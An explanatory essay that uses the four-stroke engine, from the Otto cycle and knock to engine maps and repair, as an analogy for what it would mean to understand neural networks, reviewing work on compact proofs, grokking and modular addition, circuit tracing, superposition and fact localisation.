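A learner can also say in a few words what the other parts do. The camshaft has to open each valve once per cycle, and a cycle takes two turns of the crankshaft, so the camshaft turns at half the crankshaft's speed. Only one stroke in four delivers power, so a heavy flywheel keeps the crankshaft turning through the other three. Someone who knows this can answer what-if questions about an engine they have never seen. If a valve doesn't seal, for example, the mixture leaks out during compression and that cylinder delivers little power.

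Physics adds an estimate of how much work the engine can get out of its fuel. The estimate uses an idealised version of the four strokes called the Otto cycle, in which the cylinder holds plain air, no heat escapes through its walls, and burning adds all the heat in an instant. The efficiency η, meaning the share of the heat that becomes work, then depends on only two numbers:

η = 1 − r^(1−γ)

Here r is the compression ratio, the cylinder's volume when the piston is at the bottom divided by its volume when the piston is at the top. The constant γ measures how strongly a gas heats up when compressed, and is about 1.4 for air at ordinary temperatures.

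The formula comes from following the temperature around the cycle. Squeezing the air to 1/r of its volume multiplies its absolute temperature by r^(γ−1), and letting it expand again divides the temperature by the same factor. For r = 10 and γ = 1.4, the factor is about 2.51. If the air enters at 300 kelvin (27 °C), compression heats it to about 754. If burning then heats it to 2,512, expansion cools it to 1,000. The heat added is proportional to 2,512 − 754 = 1,758, and the heat lost in the exhaust is proportional to 1,000 − 300 = 700. The engine therefore loses 700/1,758 of the heat, or about 40%, and turns the other 60% into work. A hotter or cooler flame would give the same percentage, because it changes both differences in the same proportion.

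Real engines are much less efficient. The best ones in production cars convert somewhat more than 40% of the fuel's energy into work, and an ordinary car in traffic converts far less. Part of the gap arises because γ is lower for a hot mixture of fuel and air, and with γ = 1.3 the formula gives only 50%. Heat also escapes into the cylinder walls, the mixture takes time to burn while the piston is moving, the exhaust valve opens before the gas has finished expanding, and friction uses up some of the work.

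Nicolaus Otto built the first successful four-stroke engine in 1876. Its compression ratio was only about 2.5, for which the formula gives an efficiency of 31%, and it achieved about 14%. Otto believed it ran well because the gas formed richer and leaner layers in the cylinder. Later engineers concluded that the layers mattered little and that compressing the mixture before lighting it was the main reason it ran well. So Otto was able to design and build the engine without knowing why it worked well.

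### What engineers have to measure

According to the formula, engineers should raise the compression ratio as far as they can. When they tried this in the early twentieth century, their engines began to knock. Normally a flame spreads from the spark plug across the cylinder in a few thousandths of a second. As it spreads, it squeezes the mixture it has not yet reached. If that mixture gets hot enough, it ignites all at once, which makes a metallic pinging noise and can damage the piston.

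Thomas Midgley, who worked in Charles Kettering's laboratory in Ohio, started from the guess that fuel dyed red would absorb heat better and vaporise sooner. He had no suitable red dye to hand, so he used iodine, and the knocking eased. Then he tried real red dyes, which did nothing. He and his colleagues went on to test a long list of other substances, and in December 1921 they found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. Chemists were still working out how it did so decades later. (Countries eventually banned leaded petrol from cars because it poisoned people.)

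Engineers still rate petrol's resistance to knock by comparing it with reference fuels instead of calculating it from the petrol's chemistry. A 95-octane fuel knocks in a standard test engine just as a blend of 95% iso-octane and 5% heptane does. Many cars also have a sensor that detects knock and software that then delays the spark, which controls the knock without anyone having to predict it.

Engineers can't predict a single cycle in detail either. Even at a constant speed and throttle setting, an engine burns its mixture a little differently each cycle, partly because turbulence in the cylinder carries the flame in different directions just after ignition. To measure this variation, engineers record the cylinder pressure over several hundred cycles, calculate the work done in each, and divide the standard deviation of the work by its mean. If the result is above roughly 10%, drivers tend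 to notice that the car runs badly.

Finally, an engineer has to decide when the spark should come. They run the engine on a test bench at a few hundred combinations of speed and load, and at each one adjust the timing until the engine produces as much torque as it can without knocking. The car's computer stores the results in a table called an engine map and estimates the values in between. If the best timing is 20 degrees of crankshaft rotation before the piston reaches the top of its stroke at 2,000 revolutions per minute, and 24 degrees at 2,500, then the computer uses 22 degrees at 2,250 at the same load.

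An engine map is a grid of numbers found by trial and adjustment, much as a network's weights are. But each number in the map applies to a known speed and load, so an engineer who sees a wrong one can say when the driver will notice it. Engineers also knew what they didn't understand about knock, which was the chemistry of the last gas to burn. That gap cast no doubt on what they knew about the valves or the flywheel.

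### Design, diagnosis and repair

Benzon (2023), in *What would it mean to understand how a large language model works?*, offers a rough test of understanding. People understand toasters, cars and moon rockets in the sense that they can design and build them, diagnose their problems, and maintain and repair them, imperfectly but well enough to get things done.

Suppose a four-cylinder engine shakes and the car's computer reports that cylinder 3 isn't firing. A mechanic can swap the ignition coils of cylinders 2 and 3. If the fault moves to cylinder 2, the coil is bad; otherwise, the mechanic checks the spark plug and the fuel injector. This takes no thermodynamics, and a physicist who can derive the Otto formula might not know how to do it. Together, people with these different kinds of knowledge pass every part of the test for engines.

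For chatbots, Benzon makes much the same distinction as Gyges, between the program that people wrote and the model it produced. GPT-3's model has 175 billion adjustable numbers. Programmers can design, debug and repair the program, but they design the model only indirectly, through training. They repair it mainly by training it further, although researchers have tried to repair individual parts.

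We can sometimes diagnose a network's behavior without looking inside it. Benzon gave ChatGPT the words "long endure. We are", which straddle two sentences of the Gettysburg Address. ChatGPT named the speech correctly, but the passage it quoted as the context did not contain those words. Benzon inferred that it had not found them by searching the text as a word processor would. Like a good mechanic, he used a symptom to rule out a cause. But a mechanic who has ruled out the ignition coil has only a few other causes to check. Benzon proposes an associative memory that works like a hologram, though the symptom doesn't favor that explanation over many others.

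Benzon also argues that everyone can see how a car's wheels relate to its movement, so we know what the engine has to supply, but we have no comparable account of how nouns and verbs relate to telling a story or explaining something. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* runs to 1,860 pages, but it describes only sentences, not the mechanism that produces them. Benzon concludes that there is almost no chance of discovering the mechanisms of language by poking around inside chatbots.

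Benzon is right that an observer who doesn't know what a machine is for will struggle to interpret its parts. But researchers don't always need to know the method in advance. They worked out that some language models add by rotation, although no engineer had chosen that method. Addition was an easy case because anyone can check a sum. Saying what a good story requires is much harder, so his worry is more serious for storytelling.

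### The scholar and the Toyota Corolla

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq used the engine to describe what he thinks his field is missing. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a running page of notes he opened on the forum LessWrong in July 2024, he objects to how much attention researchers give to complete descriptions of networks. Some hope to describe every part of a network and check that each looks safe, and they worry about how to trade a description's completeness against its length. Bushnaq considers this premature because he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk at all, just as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move.

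He wants "a basic understanding of combustion engines", not a blueprint of every plate and cable in the Corolla. For a language model, this would be a sketch of Python code that he could write himself and that could talk without any training. Lillicrap and Kording's test of writing a network without training it is similar. The hand-written Breakout networks passed a small version of that test, but nobody has done the same for conversation.

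One researcher who replied to Bushnaq's note doubted that the sketch exists, since language models may not have a few key "gears" to find. This researcher guessed that any short account would be disappointing and that an illuminating one might be tremendously complex. Another asked how good the code has to be, over how wide a range of abilities, and in how many lines. The history of the engine suggests that the requirements can be quite lenient. Otto's 1876 engine wasted most of its fuel, but it would still have shown the scholar how a Corolla moves. A program that talked clumsily might show Bushnaq what he wants to know, provided that it worked on the same principles as GPT-4. That condition matters because programmers can also produce clumsy talk with tricks that GPT-4 may not use.

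Several people suggested starting with TinyStories, a set of small networks that write simple children's stories. When someone in the thread tried them, a one-layer network wrote about a girl who jumps into a horn, sees white smoke above her while flying, and decides to fly down for a closer look. A two-layer network wrote a nearly coherent story about a lazy bear who visits a mountain with a bird and eats fruit there. Another participant guessed that translating such a network into ordinary code would produce tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled rules, though nobody in the thread had made such a translation. If the guess is right, Bushnaq's sketch doesn't exist even for a network that writes at a small child's level.

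A researcher who co-wrote a paper on proofs about networks objected to the way Bushnaq measures length. The researcher argued for shortening the full trace, the record of every step the network performs on every example, rather than the list of weights. In the researcher's analogy, a 17th-century scholar who knew that a spark can jump between two pieces of metal, and that petrol ignites and expands, could follow a frame-by-frame account of the Corolla and eventually be convinced that the car can move. The only remaining job would be to make the account fit in one person's head. For networks, people already have the building blocks, the elementary arithmetic operations.

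The point about length seems right. A four-cylinder engine that runs at 3,000 revolutions per minute for an hour goes through 360,000 cycles. The phrase "intake, compression, power, exhaust, and repeat" greatly shortens the record of that hour, but it doesn't shorten the parts list. The reply is also closer to Bushnaq's view here than it seems, because a basic understanding of combustion engines is a short account of what engines do.

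The comparison between sparks and arithmetic operations is weaker. A spark explains one step in the engine's cycle, so a scholar who knows about sparks is already thinking in terms of steps. A multiplication inside a network is more like a collision between two gas molecules in the engine. Someone who knew the laws of collisions and had a record of every molecule could check each collision without ever noticing the four strokes. Nearly all of the remaining difficulty would be making the account small enough for one person to understand.

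A real 17th-century scholar would probably have needed less help than either side supposes. In the 1670s, Christiaan Huygens worked on an engine in which exploding gunpowder drove air out of a cylinder, so that atmospheric pressure then pushed a piston down. He could have grasped the main idea of the Corolla from one sentence about burning fuel that pushes a piston. Nobody has found a comparable sentence for a chatbot or shown that one exists.

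### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

The reply relied on *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Jason Gross, who came to networks from software verification, has suggested in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies* that an explanation of what a network does on a set of examples could be defined as a formal proof. The 2024 experiment tested this idea on a very small problem.

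The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network started from different random weights and had a single attention head, a component that gives every input a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and passes on a blend of the inputs in those proportions. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible four-number sequences.

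Inspecting the weights revealed a simple method. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and the head then copies whichever number gets the most. For example, with the inputs 7, 12, 10 and 11, the 12 gets about 73% of the attention, the 11 gets 21%, the 10 gets 6%, and the 7 gets almost nothing, so the network outputs 12. The copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but it is rare for all four numbers to be that small.

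A proof here is a calculation on a network's weights that gives a lower bound on its true accuracy, together with a mathematical argument that the calculation gives a valid bound for any weights. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Running the network on half the possible sequences and finding every answer right proves that the accuracy is at least 50%.

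Running the network on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 17 million, gives its exact accuracy. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network. Gross explained to Filan (2025), in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that it takes about a minute for sequences of four numbers. For twenty numbers, there would be about 10³⁶ sequences, too many for any computer to run.

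The researchers shortened the proof by using what they knew about the network. Its attention head only blends its inputs, and their order makes almost no difference. So if the network is right about (50, 20, 20, 10), (50, 30, 30, 10) and a few other sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right about (50, 20, 30, 10). The researchers therefore only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The amount of checking grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs, but only slowly with the length of the sequences.

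Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three. Numbers well below the largest get so little attention that these proofs can use a single worst case for all of them.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy that it guarantees | Numbers still needed to describe the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
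| Best sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. This is strong evidence that the researchers had found something true about how these networks work. Going from the cubic proof to the best sub-cubic one shortens the proof by a much smaller factor and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all, and some guaranteed almost nothing.

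They also compared the guarantees that the same kind of proof gave for different networks. Many of the shorter proofs approximate the attention scores with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. The guarantee tended to be better for networks that followed this pattern more closely. So the quality of the guarantee is a rough measure of how faithful the explanation is, which a plausible story about a network does not provide by itself.

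Gross told Filan that finding proofs of a reasonable size is "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network. This claim goes further than the evidence, because a proof's length measures only the work of checking it, not the work of finding it. Anyone can check in a few seconds that 8,051 is 83 × 97 without learning how to factor another number. A computer might likewise find a short proof about a network that doesn't help anyone who reads it understand the network better. Gross and colleagues also say that their proofs, which confirmed and graded an explanation they already had, did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

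### The trouble with small errors

In each of these networks, one pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention scores. Its strength is about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest pattern. The rest looks like noise, and Gross thinks the networks might even do slightly better without it, but a proof still has to account for the noise, however harmless it looks.

The attention scores come from multiplying several grids of numbers together. The noise in each grid is small, but anyone who wants to avoid doing the multiplication has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues did this, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. Their networks were small enough that they could do the multiplication instead. A large network has nonlinear steps in between, such as replacing negative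 sums with zero, and working through all their possible interactions may take as long as running the network on every input.

Engine makers have a similar problem because parts are never exactly the right size. Suppose ten metal spacers are stacked, and each may be up to 0.1 mm too thick or too thin. In the worst case, the stack is off by 1 mm. If the errors are independent and all sizes within the limit are equally likely, more than 95% of stacks will be within 0.4 mm of the intended height. A manufacturer who can accept a few rejects will design for 0.4 mm.

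Gross and colleagues suggest a similar move for networks, from worst-case proofs to arguments about the typical case. But a machine shop makes its spacers separately, while training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so their errors may not be independent. Gross reports that when he replaced the noise in one of the networks with random numbers, the real noise was about four standard deviations worse than random. He suspects this is because training rarely requires the network to get small maximums right. A typical-case argument that treated the noise as random would therefore have been somewhat too optimistic, even for this simple network.

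### Later work on compact proofs

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to test mechanistic explanations produced by any method, and lists two follow-up studies, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. In March 2025, Gross described two lines of work to Filan, one of which tries to train networks further so that the useless noise shrinks until a proof can deal with it.

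The other approach uses crosscoders, which are small auxiliary networks that re-express the internal numbers from all the layers of a larger network as a few active "features" chosen from a long list. The plan is to calculate how accurate the network would be if the crosscoder described it perfectly, and then to limit how wrong the crosscoder can be. This should take less computation because there are fewer features to work through than examples. But it is valid only if the features hardly affect one another, which has to be checked for every pair, and 10,000 features make about 50 million pairs. Gross said that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks, which is encouraging, though he was describing a plan rather than a result.

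A crosscoder can contain more numbers than the network it describes and still be useful if the aim is to shorten the trace. Similarly, a workshop manual may be much thicker than an engine's parts list, but it makes each repair quicker because the mechanic needs only a few pages at a time. Since his note, Bushnaq has also worked on shorter descriptions, as joint first author of a paper subtitled "Minimizing Mechanistic Description Length". His co-author Lee Sharkey discussed the paper in Filan (2025), *41 - Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*.

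### Maps, spare parts and replays

Much of what developers know about chatbots comes from measurement, as an engine map does. They try a chatbot on thousands of questions and record how often it is right. But an engine map works because a few quantities, such as speed and load, describe nearly all the conditions that matter, and because the best spark timing usually changes little between neighbouring entries. Prompts can't be mapped this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts just ten pieces long, and changing "can" to "can't" may reverse the correct answer. Test scores therefore measure a chatbot's average performance on questions like those tested, much as pressure records measure an engine's average behaviour over many cycles, but they are much less reliable for predicting its answers to particular prompts that weren't tested.

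Mechanics also depend on spare parts. A new coil works because every engine of the same model has the same parts in the same places. Two networks trained in the same way from different random weights generally have no such match, and a unit from one would be useless in the other. But all 151 of the networks that pick the largest number used the same method, so someone who had studied one of them knew a good deal about the rest, just as a mechanic who knows one engine knows others of the same model. This doesn't always hold, since the two staircase-light networks use different methods for the same task.

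Networks are easier to study than engines in one respect. An engineer who wants to know why a particular cycle misfired can never run that cycle again, and the few sensors that survive inside a hot cylinder measure only a small part of what happens there. Anyone with a network's weights can replay a forward pass, with only tiny rounding differences, and inspect any step of it.

With this access, researchers could describe the method used by the network that picks the largest number. They could also identify what they had failed to shorten, mainly the copying step and the noise. They knew which parts they didn't understand, just as early engineers knew they didn't understand knock. Nobody can yet specify what they don't understand about a chatbot in this way.

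## Can the workings of a network be recovered by taking it apart?

A child can learn a good deal about how a bicycle works by taking it apart. Interpretability researchers hope to work out a network's procedure in a similar way, by examining its pieces and removing or changing some of them. But when they reach a conclusion about a large network, nobody has the right answer to check it against. Biologists have the same problem, and a few have asked how well their methods would work on machines that engineers already understand.

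### A broken radio and a games console

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined how his fellow biologists would repair an old transistor radio. They know only that it is a box that is supposed to play music. They obtain many identical working radios, sort the hundred or so components by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. Someone finds a wire whose loss stops the music. It leads to a long metal rod, which they name the Most Important Component. Someone else finds a graphite object that some radios need instead of the rod, and the two camps argue until another researcher discovers a switch that determines which object matters. (The rod and the graphite object are presumably aerials for different wavebands.)

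The biologists end up with a list of every part, every connection and the effect of removing each part. With it they can fix a radio that has a burnt component, because the damage is visible. The list doesn't help if several adjustable components are out of tune, because you can't tell their settings from how the parts look or how they are connected. A trained repairman could still fix the radio. Lazebnik thinks this is because engineers share a standard, quantitative language for describing circuits.

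A neural network is like a radio in which nearly every component is adjustable. Researchers can read every setting, but they lack words like the repairman's "amplifier" for parts larger than a component and smaller than the whole. Lillicrap and Kording had much the same gap in mind when they asked for an "intermediate language".

Kording had already helped turn Lazebnik's idea into an experiment. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I. A nearly identical version ran an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors so accurately that a simulation could run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

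Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory and decodes it, a circuit does any arithmetic, and the chip stores the result. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods from neuroscience would produce a similar description.

Jonas and Kording first tried the equivalent of brain damage on a simulated microprocessor. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of each of three games. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors that stopped only one game are parts of simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and that game may need a particular circuit while starting up when the others don't. A researcher who knew nothing about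 computers might wrongly conclude that some transistors specialise in Donkey Kong.

The other methods did little better:

| Method | What it found | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few with a strong preference for some brightness | None of these was directly related to the brightness |
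| Average the activity over each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Some real influences between circuits | It missed one obvious influence and reported another that doesn't exist |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip carries out an instruction |

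According to the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some neuroscientists who heard Jonas present this work accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains behave variably, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. A chip can run any number of programs, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware".

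Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains and chips differ, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. They ask why anyone should expect methods that fail on a simple processor to work on a brain. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't prove that the methods fail on brains. A stethoscope is useful for examining a chest even though it reveals nothing about a laptop. The experiment was also narrow, because the simulated games barely got past starting up. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that they could have searched for adding circuits if they had known that such circuits exist.

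Researchers can run any experiment on a trained network, as they can on the simulated chip. But as in a brain, learning has shaped the connections themselves, so Sejnowski's complaint about software and hardware mostly doesn't apply.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, removed parts one at a time from a small network that had evolved to play Space Invaders. The intact network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human. Removing one neuron along with all 11 of its connections did almost no harm, but cutting only the connection from that neuron back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Similarly, removing the heater from a room only leaves it chilly, but removing just the thermostat may let the heater make the room unbearable.

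Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many different combinations of neurons and averaged how much each neuron added to the score of the groups it was in. Economists call this average a Shapley value. By this measure, the neuron that had seemed useless was the most important in the network. So even in a network this small, removing neurons one at a time can give the wrong answer about which ones matter. Removing them in combination ranks them better but still doesn't explain how the network plays.

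### Adding on a dial

Researchers have done much better with a network that learned clock arithmetic, which it does by rotation, as some language models do. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using 113 numbers instead of a clock's 12, so that 100 + 50 = 37. They trained a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to add nearly all the others correctly.

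To follow its method, picture a dial with 113 marks and a hand that starts at the top. On "dial 14", each number moves the hand by 14 times that many marks, so 1 moves it 14 marks and 2 moves it 28. The network uses five such dials, with step sizes k of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It records the position of each hand by its cosine and sine, which state how far up and how far to the right the hand points. If w = 2πk/113 is the angle of one step, the procedure for adding a and b is:

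1. A lookup table turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these to find where the hand ends up after both moves:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights turn the hand back by c and measure how near it is to the top:
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
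4. The network adds up these cosines over the five dials and chooses the c with the highest total.

For the right answer, every hand returns to the top, and each cosine is 1. One dial would hardly be enough to pick out the right answer, because on dial 14 an answer that is 8 too high leaves the hand just one mark from the top and scores 0.998. On dial 35, the same answer leaves the hand almost at the bottom and scores −0.99. If the cosines from all five dials are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores about 1.4.

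Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account in several ways. The lookup table could have used any of 56 dials, but only six had a noticeable strength, and the rest of the network made significant use of just five. Those five reproduced the weights leading from the neurons to the answers with an error of under 0.55%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula based on a single dial.

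The most convincing tests involved changing the network. When the researchers replaced the output of those 433 neurons with the formula, the network's accuracy stayed the same. Deleting any of the five dials from the final scores greatly increased the network's error, but deleting everything except the five dials reduced the error by 70%. The leftovers were slightly harmful noise, and Gross suspects the same of the noise in the networks that pick the largest of four numbers. A mistaken explanation would very probably have failed this test, because deleting everything it left out should have ruined the network's performance.

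Nanda and colleagues had the conditions that Jonas and Kording said were missing from their own experiment. The network performed a single operation, and the researchers found out what kind of structure to look for. They also removed dials rather than individual neurons. Deleting neurons one at a time would have made little difference, since dozens of neurons contribute to the same dial.

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues see progress that the test scores did not show. The network memorised its training examples early, but its answers to new sums stayed poor until after about 10,000 passes through the examples, when they quickly became almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". By measuring how much the network relied on the five dials, Nanda and colleagues saw the general method forming from about pass 1,400. The scores rose sharply only later,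 as training removed the memorised answers. They still had no way to predict when the improvement would come.

An image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures uses the same trigonometry, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026). But the method depends on the design of the network. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites earlier work in which networks without attention learned this kind of addition but didn't use the trigonometric identities.

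Nanda and colleagues say they "fully" reverse-engineered their network, while *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that fully understanding how transformers do this task is still a challenge, particularly for theory. Both can be right, because someone may know the algorithm a network uses without knowing a general principle that explains why training produces it.

### Looking inside a chatbot

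Addition on a dial is one procedure in a tiny network, and Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and applied it to a real chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train a substitute for parts of the chatbot. Like a crosscoder, the substitute expresses the chatbot's internal numbers in terms of features that people can often recognise. For a given prompt, the researchers then draw a graph of which features strengthen which others on the way to the output. Finally, they change some of the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

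In one test, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows features for "Texas" becoming active and contributing to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". In this case, the model used an intermediate step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights another finding, that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

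The researchers say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even a successful graph leaves things out, such as why an attention head attends to one word rather than another. Each graph also describes only one prompt, whereas the account of the dials covers all 12,769 sums. The graph of how a model got from Dallas to Austin is good evidence that it can combine two facts, but researchers have to trace many more prompts to learn when it does this and when it just recalls a phrase from its training text.

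Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask what a model is ready to talk about while it works. They let h stand for the list of internal numbers at some layer. They then calculate J, a grid of numbers that gives the average effect of a small change in h on the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, over a thousand prompts. Apart from some rescaling, their "Jacobian lens" is:

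scores = W × J × h

W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each word or word piece. The few highest-scoring words are those that h makes the model more likely, on average, to output at some point.

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that were in neither the prompt nor the output. To check that the representations the lens had found mattered, the researchers suppressed them. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare this small, reportable part of the model's activity to the "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning.

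(Stanislas Dehaene, one of the neuroscientists who developed that theory, wrote a commentary on the results with Lionel Naccache. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the report changed during their exchanges with one of the researchers, partly in response to their queries. This is more outside scrutiny than most such claims get, though these critics were not working at arm's length.)

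The lens produces mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it finds only concepts with a single entry in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the workspace only approximately and incompletely, and most of the model's features lie outside the workspace. The method searches for things the model could put into words, so it's unsurprising that people can read what it finds, and its success doesn't show that the model's other features are equally readable.

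It also reveals more about the contents the model is working with than about how the model uses them. The researchers' interventions show that these contents affect the result, but the arithmetic that gets from one item to the next is still unexplained. *J-Space* (2026), an article posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, remarks that people have already heard several times that researchers can read a chatbot's thoughts. The results differ, though, because circuit tracing follows the steps for a single prompt, while the lens gives a quick reading of the contents for any prompt.

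### Does a network have parts?

A spark plug sits in one place and does the same job in every engine cycle, and a mechanic can say what will happen if it fails. Engineers also build a network from components, such as layers, attention heads and neurons, but training doesn't require each one to have a job that a person could name.

One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has numbers to represent them with. Suppose a layer has room for just two numbers and has to record which of three topics an article mentions. It can give each topic its own pair:

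- cricket: (1, 0)
- cheese: (−0.5, 0.87)
- volcanoes: (−0.5, −0.87)

These are three arrows, each a third of a turn from the next. To check for a topic, the next layer multiplies each number in the stored pair by the matching number in that topic's own pair, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with zero. For an article about cricket, the check for cricket gives 1. The checks for cheese and volcanoes both give −0.5, which becomes zero.

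If an article mentions both cricket and cheese, the layer stores the sum of their pairs, (0.5, 0.87). The checks for cricket and cheese then give about 0.5 each, which is weaker but still correct, and the check for volcanoes still gives zero. If an article mentions all three topics, the pairs cancel out and the layer stores (0, 0). The scheme therefore works only if the topics rarely occur together, which is true of most topics. A layer with thousands of numbers instead of two has room for far more arrows that hardly interfere with each other.

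Neither of the two numbers stands for a topic, and deleting the first would damage the record of all three. This helps explain why studying neurons one by one often reveals so little. Someone who knew the three arrows could still read the record perfectly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe features as unseen things that researchers have to posit and then discover, like subatomic particles. But a large network doesn't come with a list of its arrows. Crosscoders and similar tools can produce one, though a different tool may produce a different list. OpenAI has instead trained small models in which most weights are zero, so that their circuits are easier to separate.

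People also expect a part to have a location. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method for locating facts in a language model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model continues with "Seattle". The researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model lost the answer, then restored the original internal numbers in one place at a time. Restoring them in certain middle layers brought "Seattle" back, which suggested that the model stores the fact there. Editing the weights in those layers could also make the model place the Space Needle in another city.

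A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact helped with editing it. They could often change a fact just as well by editing a layer other than the one where the method had located it. Knowing the location was almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit.

Some of this would happen in an engine too. Knock starts in the last gas to burn, but engineers cure it by changing the fuel or delaying the spark. In a transformer, each layer adds its contribution to a running total that all later layers can read, so a later layer can correct an earlier layer's contribution while the earlier layer stays unchanged. The finding therefore doesn't prove that facts have no location.

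But engineers can say why delaying the spark prevents knock, while the researchers expected the location to matter and it didn't. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that a description of a system is faithful if it lets people predict the smallest intervention that would change the system's behaviour in the way they want. A map of where a model stores its facts fails this standard if it doesn't help anyone choose where to make a change. The account of the five dials comes much closer to meeting it, because it correctly predicted what the network could and couldn't do without.

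Networks therefore seem to have parts in a weaker sense than engines do. The dials and the Texas features have identifiable roles, and changing them has predictable effects. But they are patterns spread across many units, researchers have to find them separately in each network, and nobody has shown that such parts account for most of what a large model does.

### Weights that look like noise

A physics example might suggest that some networks have no structure to find. *Is the end of Insight in sight?* (Tucny, Durve and Succi, 2025) examines a network that calculates how a very thin gas flows past a regular array of cylinders. Molecules in such a gas travel a long way between collisions, so the usual equations for fluids are no longer accurate. Physicists instead use the Boltzmann equation, which describes how many molecules move at each velocity in each place. The network takes a position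 and a measure of how thin the gas is, and gives the velocity, pressure and stresses there. It has nine hidden layers of 100 neurons.

Its designers trained it on data from a simulation of the Boltzmann equation, and it reproduced the flow. They then looked for traces of the physics in the weights. An ordinary computer program for this problem divides space into a grid in which each point exchanges gas only with its neighbours, so the program's table of coefficients has large blocks of zeros and a band of numbers near the diagonal. The network's weights had no such pattern. In both the first and the last of the deep layers, a histogram of the weights was a bell curve centred on zero, which random numbers would also give. Tucny and colleagues conclude that the network matched the simulation's results in a way that has no explainable link to the physics.

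A histogram of a network's weights shows how many weights have each value, but not where they are. Similarly, shuffling all the letters in a novel would leave the letter counts the same but destroy the story. When Fakhar and Hilgetag shuffled the connection weights of their Space Invaders network, its average score fell from 337 to 129, no better than random moves. The set of weights was unchanged, so whatever the network had learned was in their arrangement.

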